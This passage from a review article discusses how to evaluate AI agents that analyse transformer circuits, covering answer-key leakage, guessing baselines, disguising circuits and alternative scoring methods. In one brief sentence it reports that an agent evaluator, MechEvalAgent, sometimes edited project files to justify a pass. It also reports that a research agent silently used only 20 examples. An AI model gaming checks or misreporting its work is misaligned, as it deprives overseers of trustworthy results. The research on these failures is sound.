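Khan and colleagues then removed one stage of HYVE at a time. Without the observation stage, HYVE proposes its first hypothesis before measuring anything, but still tests it. Without the validation stage, HYVE observes the component and keeps its first hypothesis without testing it.

| Backbone | Tags: full | Tags: no observation | Tags: no validation | Tasks: full | Tasks: no observation | Tasks: no validation |
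|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 66% | 70% | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 72% | 73% | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 73% | 69% | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 65% | 68% | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Both stages help, and their effect on tasks is sometimes large. But most of the tag score remains without any causal test. Dropping validation lowered scores by 4 to 7 points for the three commercial backbones and raised Qwen's slightly.

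Each reduced version still has access to one kind of experiment. If observation and validation provide similar information, removing either one would hurt performance little, even if the experiments as a whole were essential. So these results don't show how well HYVE would do with no experiments, which is the comparison needed to tell how much it can guess.

### How far guessing goes

The tag counts give a rough idea of how well guessing could do. A rule that labels every MLP layer a Mapper and every attention head an Aggregator gets 72 of the 120 MLP layers and 32 of the 43 heads right, or 104 of 163 components (64%). The rule needs only the component's type, which is part of the name HYVE receives.

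The reported tag accuracies of 67% to 79% look much less impressive against this baseline. Claude's 79% is about 129 components, 25 more than the rule tags correctly. Qwen tagged only about 5 more than the rule. It also described just a quarter of the tasks correctly, so it probably didn't understand many of the circuits whose components it tagged correctly.

The rule picks the most common tag for each type, which requires knowing the tag counts in advance. An agent without those counts can still rule out several tags. Only heads move information between positions, so a head must be an Aggregator or a Router, and an MLP layer must be one of the other three. Picking at random among the tags that fit would score 38%, compared with 20% for picking among all five.

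The written descriptions are a better test because nobody can tell from the words "MLP layer" that a component detects "x", but the input-output examples can still reveal the answer. Going by the task descriptions in InterpBench, about 50 of the 84 tasks apply one function to each element separately, such as cubing a number or checking whether it is prime. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so a program like this usually needs only one MLP layer, whose role is then the same as the task. An agent that sees 2 become 8 and 3 become 27 can write "cubes each element" without looking inside the network.

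Claude Code took this shortcut in the 4 cases described earlier. Khan and colleagues had given it 31 of the circuits and the same information as HYVE, but let it choose its own method. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code performed a causal intervention in only 15 cases and relied on observation alone in 12 others. It still described 77% of the tasks correctly, the same as HYVE. HYVE did better on tags and component descriptions, so its experiments may have helped it more with these than with describing the overall task. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two systems also differ in their instructions and in how often their code works.

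When HYVE describes the task, its instructions require it to prioritize the examples over the mechanisms it has found if the two conflict. This is sensible for getting the task right, but it means the task score partly measures how well the backbone spots patterns in a few sequences, which language models can do without interpretability tools.

If about 50 of the tasks are so easy to guess, it is surprising that no backbone's descriptions score above 0.59. Experiments may sometimes lead agents away from the obvious answer. For instance, HYVE once looked at the activations of an MLP layer in a spam detector, whose real job is to spot certain keywords, and decided that the layer was combining features from earlier tokens, which an MLP layer cannot do by itself. Running each backbone without any experiments, the control suggested earlier for natural circuits, would help show how common this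 is.

### Whether the answer key can still leak

A constructed circuit has no published human analysis, but its answer key may still be public. Lindner and colleagues published the frac_prevs program in January 2023 and explained what each layer of the compiled model does. A backbone that can recall this paper can report that the first MLP detects "x" and that attention in the next layer computes the fraction. InterpBench keeps each component in the same layer, so the same answer applies to its model. The random assignment of heads hides very little here, because HYVE already has the information that head 1.2 is the only head in the circuit.

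Recall is probably a much smaller problem for most of the other programs, because they are obscure and RASP itself seems to be rare in training data. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tested language models on writing RASP programs for 101 simple tasks. GPT-4-turbo did best, solving 57 with five attempts at each, but it could solve 96% of the same tasks in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer suspect that its training data contained too little RASP. Current models are far better at programming, so this result is weak evidence about them.

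The protection will also weaken over time. The RASP programs and the InterpBench labels have been public since 2024, and Khan and colleagues released their role labels in 2026, so later backbones may have trained on all of them. This is how Haklay and colleagues ended up testing Claude on a circuit it could already recite. Anyone who reuses the 84 circuits should first run the same kind of closed-book probe on their backbone.

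### Making new circuits

Researchers can replace a constructed benchmark when it leaks, unlike a set of famous circuits. They can write new programs after a backbone's training cutoff, train new transformers and keep the labels private. The backbone then cannot recall the answer key, although it might still have seen a similar program in training.

Training the models now takes more effort than writing the programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer had to write many of their 121 programs by hand, which a current model could probably do for them. Training one of the original InterpBench models usually took only one to eight hours on a single graphics card. But when Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied SIIT to 30 more programs from TracrBench in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, only 8 of the resulting models passed their check. InterpBench had already used 59 of the 121 programs, so the remaining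 ones may have been unusually difficult. Even so, producing 80 new circuits would probably require training many more than 80 models.

This filtering could also affect what the benchmark measures, because if SIIT succeeds mainly on simple programs, agents will tend to be able to guess the fresh circuits. InterpBench's large share of elementwise tasks suggests that this may already have happened, though TracrBench contains many simple programs to begin with.

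New circuits prevent recall, but to reduce guessing as well, their designers would have to choose programs whose components are not obvious from the examples. One way is to train two transformers that give the same answers by different methods. For example, InterpBench includes a task that checks whether all the elements of a list are equal. One program could compare every element with the first, and another could compare every element with the one before it. For the list "a b b", both programs give the answer that the elements are not all equal, but the first program finds mismatches at positions 2 and 3, while the other finds one only at position 2.

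An agent could not work out which of the two programs it was studying from input-output examples alone, but it could by swapping a component's output. It would have to use its experiments to describe both networks correctly, since an agent that guessed would give the same description twice. Such pairs would be very hard to arrange with natural circuits, because nobody can choose which algorithm an ordinary model learns. In the published results, no one has yet built them for testing agents.

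Balancing the tags would be a simpler improvement. If the MLP layers had equal numbers of Mappers, Combiners and Indicators, and the heads had equal numbers of Aggregators and Routers, a rule based on component type could no longer score 64%.

### What small circuits leave out

The hardest limitation to fix is that these circuits are small and tidy. Each model does one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for thousands. RASP also describes programs with definite answers. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that it can't express components that only make some words a little more or less likely, as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit do.

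Experiments on constructed circuits also give unusually clear results. In 11 of the 16 main InterpBench models, swapping the output of any component in the circuit changed the answer essentially every time. When Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, swapping a component's output changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside the circuit. Some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. An agent that can interpret the results from constructed circuits may well struggle with effects as small as those in GPT-2 small.

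Ordinary training can also produce circuits like the ones in these benchmarks, at least in small models with simple tasks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers that had learned algorithmic tasks through ordinary training. They often recovered simple RASP programs from models that also worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on. This result does not show whether the parts of a large language model resemble RASP programs.

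Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on InterpBench will also fail on larger models. This seems a reasonable way to read HYVE's failures, since an agent that can't write a working experiment for a two-layer network is unlikely to manage it for a larger one. High scores are harder to interpret, and even the ranking of backbones may not hold for ordinary language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions of constructed circuits, but it did the worst of the three commercial backbones when Khan and colleagues tried HYVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B.

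## Recent, relabelled and withheld circuits in ordinary trained models

Constructed circuits have known answers but are small and tidy, so a test of how well agents analyse ordinary language models has to include some natural circuits. To limit leakage on these, experimenters can choose a circuit too recent to be in the backbone's training data, disguise a famous one, or keep the answer key secret.

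### A circuit for adding three numbers

Khan and colleagues ran their agent HYVE on a recent circuit in Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 attention heads. The circuit completes sums such as "42 + 20 + 15 =". Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found it by testing how little communication between tokens the model needs to get the sum right. In the first 15 layers, no token needs information about the others' values. Heads in layers 15 and 16 then bring the three numbers to the last position, where the later layers finish the calculation. With almost all other communication between tokens removed, the model still solved 99.5% of the sums it normally gets right.

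The circuit paper gives little detail about individual components, so Khan and colleagues wrote their own answer key for ten of them. They based the key on interventions run on 99 sums, all of which the intact model gets right.

| Component | Reference role | Accuracy after disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Brings the first number to the last position | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Brings the second number | 37% |
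| Head 15.3 | Brings the third number | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for the third number | 98% (41% if 15.3 is also off) |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for the third number | 12% with 15.3 and 15.31 also off |
| MLP layer 20 | Builds features that later layers use | 74% |
| MLP layer 29 | Output points to the answer, but redundant | 100% |
| MLP layer 31 | Output points to the answer, but redundant | 99% |
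| Head 26.3 | Output points to the answer, but redundant | 100% |
| Head 28.18 | Output points to the answer, but redundant | 100% |

Khan and colleagues included the last four as traps. Under the logit lens, these components seem to produce the answer. For head 28.18, the right answer is among the top three predictions about 45% of the time, yet the model does just as well without the head. MLP layer 31 has an even stronger signal, but it gives almost the same boost to each of the three numbers and to the sum of any two, so it doesn't single out the answer.

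Three people rated HYVE's descriptions of ten components, and the majority rating counted. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone, eight descriptions were fully correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six fully correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one fully correct and seven wrong, mainly because it mistook signals that only correlate with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to show whether Claude is better than GPT-5.4, but Gemini was clearly worse.

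Claude seems to have derived its account of head 16.1 rather than recalled it. Claude first proposed that the head is a main route for the third number, and predicted that disabling it would hurt accuracy. Accuracy didn't change, so Claude dropped the claim and proposed that the head is a backup. It then disabled the head together with 15.3 and 15.31, and accuracy fell, as the new hypothesis predicted.

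The answer key is less certain for the redundant components. Disabling a component can't distinguish one that does nothing from one whose work others can take over, as the name movers in the IOI circuit showed. An agent that says MLP layer 29 helps write the answer is claiming more than the evidence supports, but it could be partly right.

### What a training cutoff protects

Khan and colleagues point out that the circuit paper appeared in September 2025, after the reported training cutoffs of all three backbones, which makes leakage less likely. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) lists a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaves a comfortable margin of about eight months.

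Reported training cutoffs are only approximate. Developers publish them to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains, and the true cutoff may be a few months later. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used data from different periods.

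*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared models' stated cutoffs with cutoffs measured from their accuracy. The two matched for GPT-5, but Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance ten quarters before its stated cutoff. This kind of error is harmless here because the model has less recent knowledge than its stated cutoff suggests. But even a measured cutoff describes general knowledge, and doesn't rule out that the training data included a particular later paper.

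Asking the model whether it knows the paper is a poor substitute for a closed-book probe. GPT-5 answered 76% of the study's factual questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. Two Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but scored only slightly above chance. This is another reason for the probe to require an answer, whatever the model says it knows.

A stricter rule would use only circuits published after the backbone's release, because released weights cannot contain anything published later. LLMLagBench warns, however, that release dates are less reliable for models available only through a developer's servers. The addition circuit fails this rule because all three backbones came out in 2026.

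Related findings can also be much older than the circuit paper. In October 2024, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reported that when Llama-3-8B handles sums with two numbers, head 16.21 attends to the first number and head 15.13 to the second, and both copy what they attend to to the last position. Two of the ten reference roles were therefore in print, with the same indices, almost a year before the circuit paper. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also found that the numbers reach the last position in layers 15 and 16. The general idea of heads that focus on the numbers in a sum was public too, for example in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024).

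An agent that remembered the two published roles could guess that the other three heads in layers 15 and 16 carry the third number. It would then name the right number for all five heads but miss that two are backups, so it would get three roles fully right. Claude must have got at least five of the other seven right, and GPT-5.4 at least three. The older literature could even have misled them about some of these. Nikankin and colleagues say that middle and late MLP layers promote the correct answer, which is an easy mistake to make about layers 29 and 31. Recall of older papers therefore can't explain most of Claude's score.

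The protection is also temporary. Chen and colleagues list cutoffs of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8 and February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so the circuit paper could have been in both models' training data. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, a month before Khan and colleagues published their case study, so the argument from cutoffs no longer held for the newest backbone when the results came out. But Chen and colleagues stress that a date before the cutoff shows only that a paper could have been in the training data, not that the model memorized it. One recent paper is much less likely to be memorized than the IOI analysis, which many others have retold.

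### Shuffling the heads

Experimenters can also keep a famous circuit and change its labels. The case for this comes from the arithmetic of a transformer, not from an experiment. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads:

$$\text{output} = \sum_h A_h\, X\, W_V^h\, W_O^h$$

Here $X$ is the residual stream entering the layer, $A_h$ holds the attention weights of head $h$, and $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the matrices that transform what the head reads. The order of a sum doesn't matter. If the experimenters move all of a head's weights from slot 9 to slot 4, and the weights in slot 4 to slot 9, the model computes exactly the same function, apart from tiny rounding differences. But the name mover that everyone knows as 9.9 is now 9.4. (In Llama-3-8B, groups of four heads share some weights, so each group has to move as a block, though heads can also change places within it.)

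Randomly shuffling the heads within each layer breaks recall that depends on indices. Suppose an agent knows the roles of all 18 IOI heads in the answer key and looks them up by index after the shuffle. It gets a head right only if the head has landed on an index that used to belong to a head with the same role. Layer 5, for example, has three induction heads among its 12 heads, so each has a 3 in 12 chance of landing on an index that the agent remembers as an induction head. Over the whole circuit, the agent would average 2.7 correct out of 18. Claude Opus 4.1, which recited 16 roles correctly, would average about 2.5.

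However, the layer numbers would still reveal most of the answers. In the IOI key, every layer except layer 10 contains heads of only one class, so an agent that remembered the class for each layer would get 17 of the 18 heads right despite the shuffle. Experimenters can't reorder the layers, because each one depends on the output of those before it.

A better way to hide which component is which is to give each one a random code name that the agent's tools translate. An agent limited to a fixed set of tools, like that of Haklay and colleagues, would then not see a component's layer or index. An agent that writes its own code to run on the model, like HYVE, would still see the layers.

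Moving weights also improves on the earlier idea of reporting one head's measurements as another's, because every experiment the agent could run, including one it codes itself, gives results consistent with the move. If the experimenters swap the weights of head 10.0, a name mover, and head 10.7, a negative name mover, an agent that recites the paper gets both heads wrong.

Experimenters could also score an agent on the same components under their real names and under code names. The difference would measure how much memory tied to the real names inflates the agent's score. Shuffling the names at random would work less well, because an agent that kept relying on its memory would score worse than one with no memory, and the comparison would overstate the inflation.

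None of this stops an agent from recalling the kinds of role, because the sentences still suggest the IOI circuit. An agent that remembers the circuit's six classes of heads only has to decide which class best fits each head's measurements. Its answers are partly derived, since it needs those measurements, but on an unstudied circuit it would also have to work out what the roles are.

### Changing the sentences or the model

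Rewording a task might disguise it, but it can also change the circuit. Mamidanna and colleagues tested their restricted version of Llama-3-8B on other ways of asking for the sum of two numbers. When the prompt read "The sum of A and B is", with numbers in place of the letters, it solved every sum that the full model solved. When the prompt was a story about John's and Jane's cookies, it solved 0.5% of them, and for a short Python program 0.1%, although the full model got nearly all of these right. The story would disguise the task better, but the published circuit no longer explains how the model solves it. Experimenters who reword a task therefore have to check whether the published circuit still applies.

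Testing on another model makes memorized indices useless, provided the model isn't too closely related. For adding three numbers, the layers that Mamidanna and colleagues identified in Llama-3-8B work equally well in its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. In two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, the transfer of the numbers has to start earlier and takes seven or eight layers instead of two. A new model also needs a new analysis, and the kinds of role may still carry over, as they mostly do between the two IOI circuits.

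### Withholding the answer key

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a related task with network access disabled. Each agent had to find the feature that best represents a concept, such as the Portuguese language, in the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, here 131,072 per layer. The agent writes test texts, sees which features respond and submits the number of one feature. It never sees the reference feature or the texts used for scoring.

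These precautions stop an agent from looking up the answer during the test, but they don't remove what the backbone learned in training. Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude no web access, yet it could still recite the IOI circuit. In SAEScientist-Bench, the reference feature for "cat" comes from a ready-made setting on Neuronpedia, a public website that documents such features. The researchers selected the other reference features themselves, but from a public set that Neuronpedia also covers. A backbone could in principle have learned in training that feature 62610 stands for cats.

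Recall was probably not a large factor. A five-digit number that appears on one page among many thousands is hard to memorize. Claude Opus 5 submitted the reference feature in 25 of its 60 attempts, but in another 27 it tested that feature and then chose a different one, which would be odd if it remembered the answer. On the cat task, it rejected a competing feature that also responded to "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". It looks like the model worked out this answer rather than recalling it, though the cat feature's number is also the one most likely to be in the training data.

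The experimenters could run a closed-book probe, asking each backbone for the 20 feature numbers without giving it any tools. A model has almost no chance of guessing the right number out of 131,072, so even one or two correct answers would be strong evidence of recall. Component roles don't allow such a clean test, because a model can often guess them.

Tan and colleagues also print all 20 reference numbers in their paper, so the answers kept from the agents they tested will be available to models trained on later text.

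### How long a released test stays clean

Other benchmarks also leak over time. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and other datasets, until developers can no longer reliably filter it out of training data. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak, for example when one model is trained on the outputs of another that was exposed to it.

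The clean period can be short. Among Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the smallest gap Chen and colleagues found between training cutoff and release was 116 days, so a new model could have been trained on a test published only four months before its release. Opus 4.8 was released about eight months after the addition circuit paper. Memorization may take longer, which is a reason to repeat the closed-book probe with every new backbone instead of relying on a fixed expiry date.

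Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing benchmark questions in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. A language model turns a prompt into stored internal values before it starts to write. The benchmark's makers would publish those values from one or a few widely used models instead of the text, and evaluators would translate them for the model they want to test. The makers would still publish the answers in plain text, on the grounds that an answer is useless to a model without the question.

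That reasoning fails for circuits, because anyone who reads the answer "head 9.9 copies names" can tell what the question was. An agent also needs readable prompts to design experiments. Makers of circuit tests would have to protect the answers instead, by analysing new circuits and keeping the results private.

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that outsiders can't easily verify private tests, and that constantly replacing a test takes a lot of work and makes scores from different years hard to compare. For circuits, a partial remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of the answer key, a short code that reveals nothing about the key's contents but would change if anyone edited them. When the team retires the circuit and releases the key, outsiders can check that the team used that key for grading, and can examine the analysis behind it.

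## Scoring explanations without a published answer key

Keeping an answer key private stops agents from recalling it but doesn't make it correct, and a new circuit has no key until experts write one. Some researchers therefore score an agent's findings against the model being studied, or check how the agent did the research.

### When the answer key is wrong

Replication-based evaluation rewards an agent for repeating a published role even if it is inaccurate. For example, head 2.6 in Pythia-160M was published as a previous token head but showed the expected pattern in only 42% of ordinary passages. It might still behave as published on IOI sentences, but Haklay and colleagues first doubted the label because of experiments their agent ran starting from IOI sentences.

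The 40 value fetchers in the entity tracking circuit are a larger case, since only 12 of them gave the right object the most attention in at least half of the examples. On the same examples, Haklay and colleagues also counted how often the logit lens showed a wrong object as the head's top prediction, and how often patching the head raised the right object's probability by at least 1%, which should be rare if the head helps. Four of the heads show how much the results vary:

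| Head | Most attention on right object | Top prediction is a wrong object | Patching helps the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |

Heads 15.5 and 18.3 fit the published role, but head 14.13 almost never attends to the right object. Head 24.5 is one of five heads whose top prediction is a wrong object in more than half of the examples.

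The published role does have some support, though. Picking one of a prompt's seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time, and all but three of the heads do better. On the patching test, none of the 40 heads scores above head 24.5's 18%. The role may describe the group reasonably well even though it fits many of the individual heads badly.

The scoring cannot reflect this. Suppose the judge rejected accurate descriptions of the 28 heads that attend mostly to the right object in fewer than half of the examples. A perfectly accurate agent would score 56% on entity tracking, while an agent that recited the answer key would score 100%. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the judge has to pick the closest published role and might still pick "value fetcher" for these heads.

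Published roles can also overlap. In the Pythia key, head 9.1 is a negative name mover and head 9.5 is a "negative copy suppression" head. Both lower the score of the right name, but 9.5 does so when the name is already strongly represented in the residual stream. An agent could describe either head accurately and still lose the point.

Even the numbers that support a published circuit depend on how they were measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the measured faithfulness of the IOI circuit and others is very sensitive to the ablation method, meaning how experimenters switch off the rest of the model. For example, they can replace its outputs with averages or with outputs from another sentence, and they can do this to whole components or only to the connections between them. The 87% that Wang and colleagues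 reported therefore reflects their method as well as the circuit, and an agent that gets a different number hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that uses no published analysis. They reason that if two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, a property they call swap-invariance.

An attention head's query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output weights determine what it writes to the residual stream. For each pair of heads, Haklay and colleagues swap the query and key weights between the two heads, measure how much the next-token probabilities change, and put the weights back. They then do the same with the value and output weights.

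They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ holds the model's probabilities before the swap, $Q$ the probabilities after it and $M$ the average of the two, then

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(Q \,\|\, M)$$

where $KL$ measures how far one set of probabilities diverges from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the two sets have no token in common. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ averages the square roots for the two swaps:

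$$d(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{attention}}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{output}}}\right)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. Exchanging the attention weights of a name mover and an S-inhibition head makes the name mover attend to "John", and the probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.125, and its square root is 0.35. Exchanging the output weights instead gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the square root of the divergence is 0.10. The distance between the two heads is the average of the two square roots, about 0.23.

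Haklay and colleagues measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts. They then scored each grouping with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well groups fit a set of distances. For head $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and $b_i$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

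and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that heads are mostly closer to their own group than to any other.

In a hypothetical example, the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are 0.05 apart, the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 are 0.10 apart, and every other pair is 0.25 apart. If the agent groups them correctly, each name mover scores (0.25 − 0.05)/0.25 = 0.8 and each previous token head scores 0.6, for an average of 0.7. If it pairs 9.6 with 2.2 and 9.9 with 4.11, the average is −0.35.

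### What the swaps showed

The table gives the silhouette scores for five tasks, with the best run in brackets. The greater-than task is missing, probably because the method compares only attention heads and all the heads in that circuit have the same role. The last column gives Kendall's τ, which measures whether groupings with higher silhouette scores also agree better with the published groups. It equals the share of pairs of runs that rank in the same order on both scores, minus the share that rank in opposite orders.

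| Task | Random | Published | Agent | One-shot | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

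The published groupings beat random ones on every task, so the swaps give some information about roles. But the best published grouping scores only 0.21 out of 1, and the one for coloured objects scores no better than the two systems' averages.

Both systems also beat the random groupings on average, but that baseline is weak. Random groupings mix heads from different token positions, whereas the systems receive each head's position and group the heads at each position separately. Shuffling heads only within each position would be a fairer baseline.

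Some runs scored higher than the published grouping. On acronyms, the best run of each system reached 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published grouping. These runs may have found a better grouping, but luck could also explain the result, since there were only eight heads and fifteen groupings per system.

The correlations are positive for four tasks, which suggests that the score and the published analyses partly measure the same thing. Haklay and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 or less for these tasks, but the p-values probably overstate the evidence because the fifteen groupings for each system come from only three separate analyses.

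On Pythia, the correlation is close to zero. One possible reason is that the published groups are wrong in places, as with head 2.6. Another is that four of the seven groups contain a single head. Such a head has no other head in its group to be close to, so it scores 0 by the usual convention, which makes the published grouping unlikely to score well.

A third possible reason comes from the arithmetic of the swap. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the attention weights of two heads in the same layer, $W_1$ and $W_2$ their combined value and output weights, and $X$ the residual stream they read. Before the swap they add $A_1 X W_1 + A_2 X W_2$ to the stream. After either swap they add $A_1 X W_2 + A_2 X W_1$, so the change is

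$$(A_1 - A_2)\,X\,(W_2 - W_1)$$

The swap test gives a result of zero if the two heads attend to the same tokens, even if their outputs have opposite effects. In Pythia, name mover head 9.4 and negative name mover head 9.1 are in the same layer, and the published analysis describes their attention patterns as similar. The test could therefore score them as near-duplicates, although one raises the name's score and the other lowers it.

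The problem doesn't always arise. In GPT-2 small, name mover 10.0 shares a layer with negative name mover 10.7. Haklay and colleagues plotted the distance from 10.0 to every other head in the circuit, and the other two name movers were closer than the heads of any other class. The attention patterns of 10.0 and 10.7 presumably differ enough for the swap to matter.

Heads that have little effect on the output also seem interchangeable whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. This could help explain why the published entity tracking groups score 0.17 even though many value fetchers don't fit their description, since each head in a group of 40 may contribute very little. Another possible explanation is that the heads do belong together but need a better description.

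The larger limitation is that the score depends only on how the agent groups the heads, not on how it describes them. If an agent switched its descriptions of the name movers and the duplicate token heads, its score would stay the same. A program could also group the heads directly from the swap distances and probably score higher than both systems without explaining anything.

An agent that only recalled the published groups could pass easily. On IOI, reciting all of them would score 0.21, higher than any of the agent's own runs and equal to the best one-shot run. This is still an improvement over a fixed key, because recall would help only as far as the published grouping fits the model. The score is mainly useful against leakage because researchers can apply it to circuits nobody has analysed, where there is nothing to recall. It would mostly be used to compare groupings of the same circuit,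 since the published groupings range from 0.02 to 0.21 and no fixed number marks a good one. Haklay and colleagues call the score a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they identify.

### Checking how the agent did the research

Bai and colleagues evaluate the research process with MechEvalAgent, a set of agents built on Claude Code. It reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Some of the questions are about coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the code carries out every step of the plan. To test reproducibility, a fresh session without access to the report repeats the work, and its results should be within 5% of the originals. MechEvalAgent also checks whether the finding generalizes to at least one example on another model and to one new input.

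The test of MechEvalAgent covered 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of these, ten replicating published analyses and ten answering open questions. The other ten were code repositories from human research. MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, plus 51 that they had missed. Agreement dropped to about 45% when the evaluator could read only the report or couldn't run the code.

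One of the extra problems was in a replication of the acronyms analysis. The research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the work. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer had not noticed.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The three experts had helped write the paper, and only one of them reviewed each project. MechEvalAgent evaluated every project three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which probably adds to the 51. In early tests, it also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and it tended to judge ambiguous work leniently.

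These checks can catch an agent reporting a remembered result that conflicts with its own data. MechEvalAgent gave a failing grade to the IOI replication that claimed strong support from a circuit with a score of −4.2%, because the conclusion contradicted the results. The human expert had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

An agent could remember the right answer, run sound experiments and report that the results agree with it. It would pass every item without having to work out the hypothesis. The framework checks for memorized information only in the session that repeats the work, not in the agent that did the original research. The generalizability items are unlikely to help either, because a single successful example is enough to pass them, and all 20 agent projects did.

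Khan and colleagues rated the experiments that their agent HYVE proposed for testing its hypotheses. An experiment got 2 points if it directly tested the main claim, 1 if it did so indirectly or incompletely, and 0 if it didn't test the claim at all.

HYVE proposed that head 1.2 of frac_prevs collects "x" signals from earlier positions and computes their running fraction. It planned to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the model's answers changed. This plan got 1 point. It would show that the model needs the head for the task, but not whether the head weights all earlier positions equally or favours those with an "x".

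Language model judges rated all the plans and ranked the four backbones in the same order as the human raters, with GPT-5.4 first and Qwen last. Because raters often disagreed about individual plans, Khan and colleagues left this rating out of the benchmark's official scores.

By design, the rating does not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. It also can't show where the hypothesis came from, and on a famous circuit the agent may be recalling the test itself. Wang and colleagues' paper describes how to check that a name mover copies whichever name it attends to. An agent that remembered this check could propose an excellent test for head 9.9 without designing it.

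Recall is easier to detect from Khan and colleagues' ratings of whether each hypothesis follows from the agent's observations. With one backbone model, the agent observed that an MLP layer's most active neurons varied with token position, then proposed that the layer transforms each token separately. The hypothesis scored 0 out of 2 because nothing in the observation supported it. On a famous circuit, an agent that added published details it hadn't observed would also lose points.

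An agent could get a low rating without recalling the published result, because agents also invent details, as Qwen often did on these obscure circuits. Recall could also get a high rating on a head like 9.9, where the first measurements fit the published role so well that a recalled hypothesis would seem to follow from them. Zhang and Li proved that a single transcript can't show whether different results would have changed the answer, and this limit applies to all these checks.

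### Testing findings on new inputs

Another approach is to ignore how the agent reached its finding and test whether the finding works. Tan and colleagues do this in SAEScientist-Bench, where an agent has to choose the feature that best represents a concept. They give the chosen feature an activation score and a steering score, and neither score requires the feature to match the reference feature.

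The activation score measures whether the feature responds to the right texts. For Portuguese, the hidden test set has eight Portuguese texts and twelve controls, such as English sentences about Portuguese grammar. Each Portuguese text forms a pair with each control, making 96 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the feature responds more strongly to the Portuguese text. The score is

$$100 \times \max(0,\; 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

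so a feature that does no better than chance gets 0. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a feature with an AUROC of 0.958, which is 92 of the 96 pairs, and scored 91.7.

The steering score measures whether the feature can change what the model writes. While the model answers 20 ordinary instructions, the experimenters add the feature's direction to its internal state. GPT-4o rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. It also rates answers written with nothing added and answers written with a random direction of the same size added. The score is the average rating with the feature added minus the higher of the other two averages, as a percentage of the 4-point maximum. A negative difference counts as 0.

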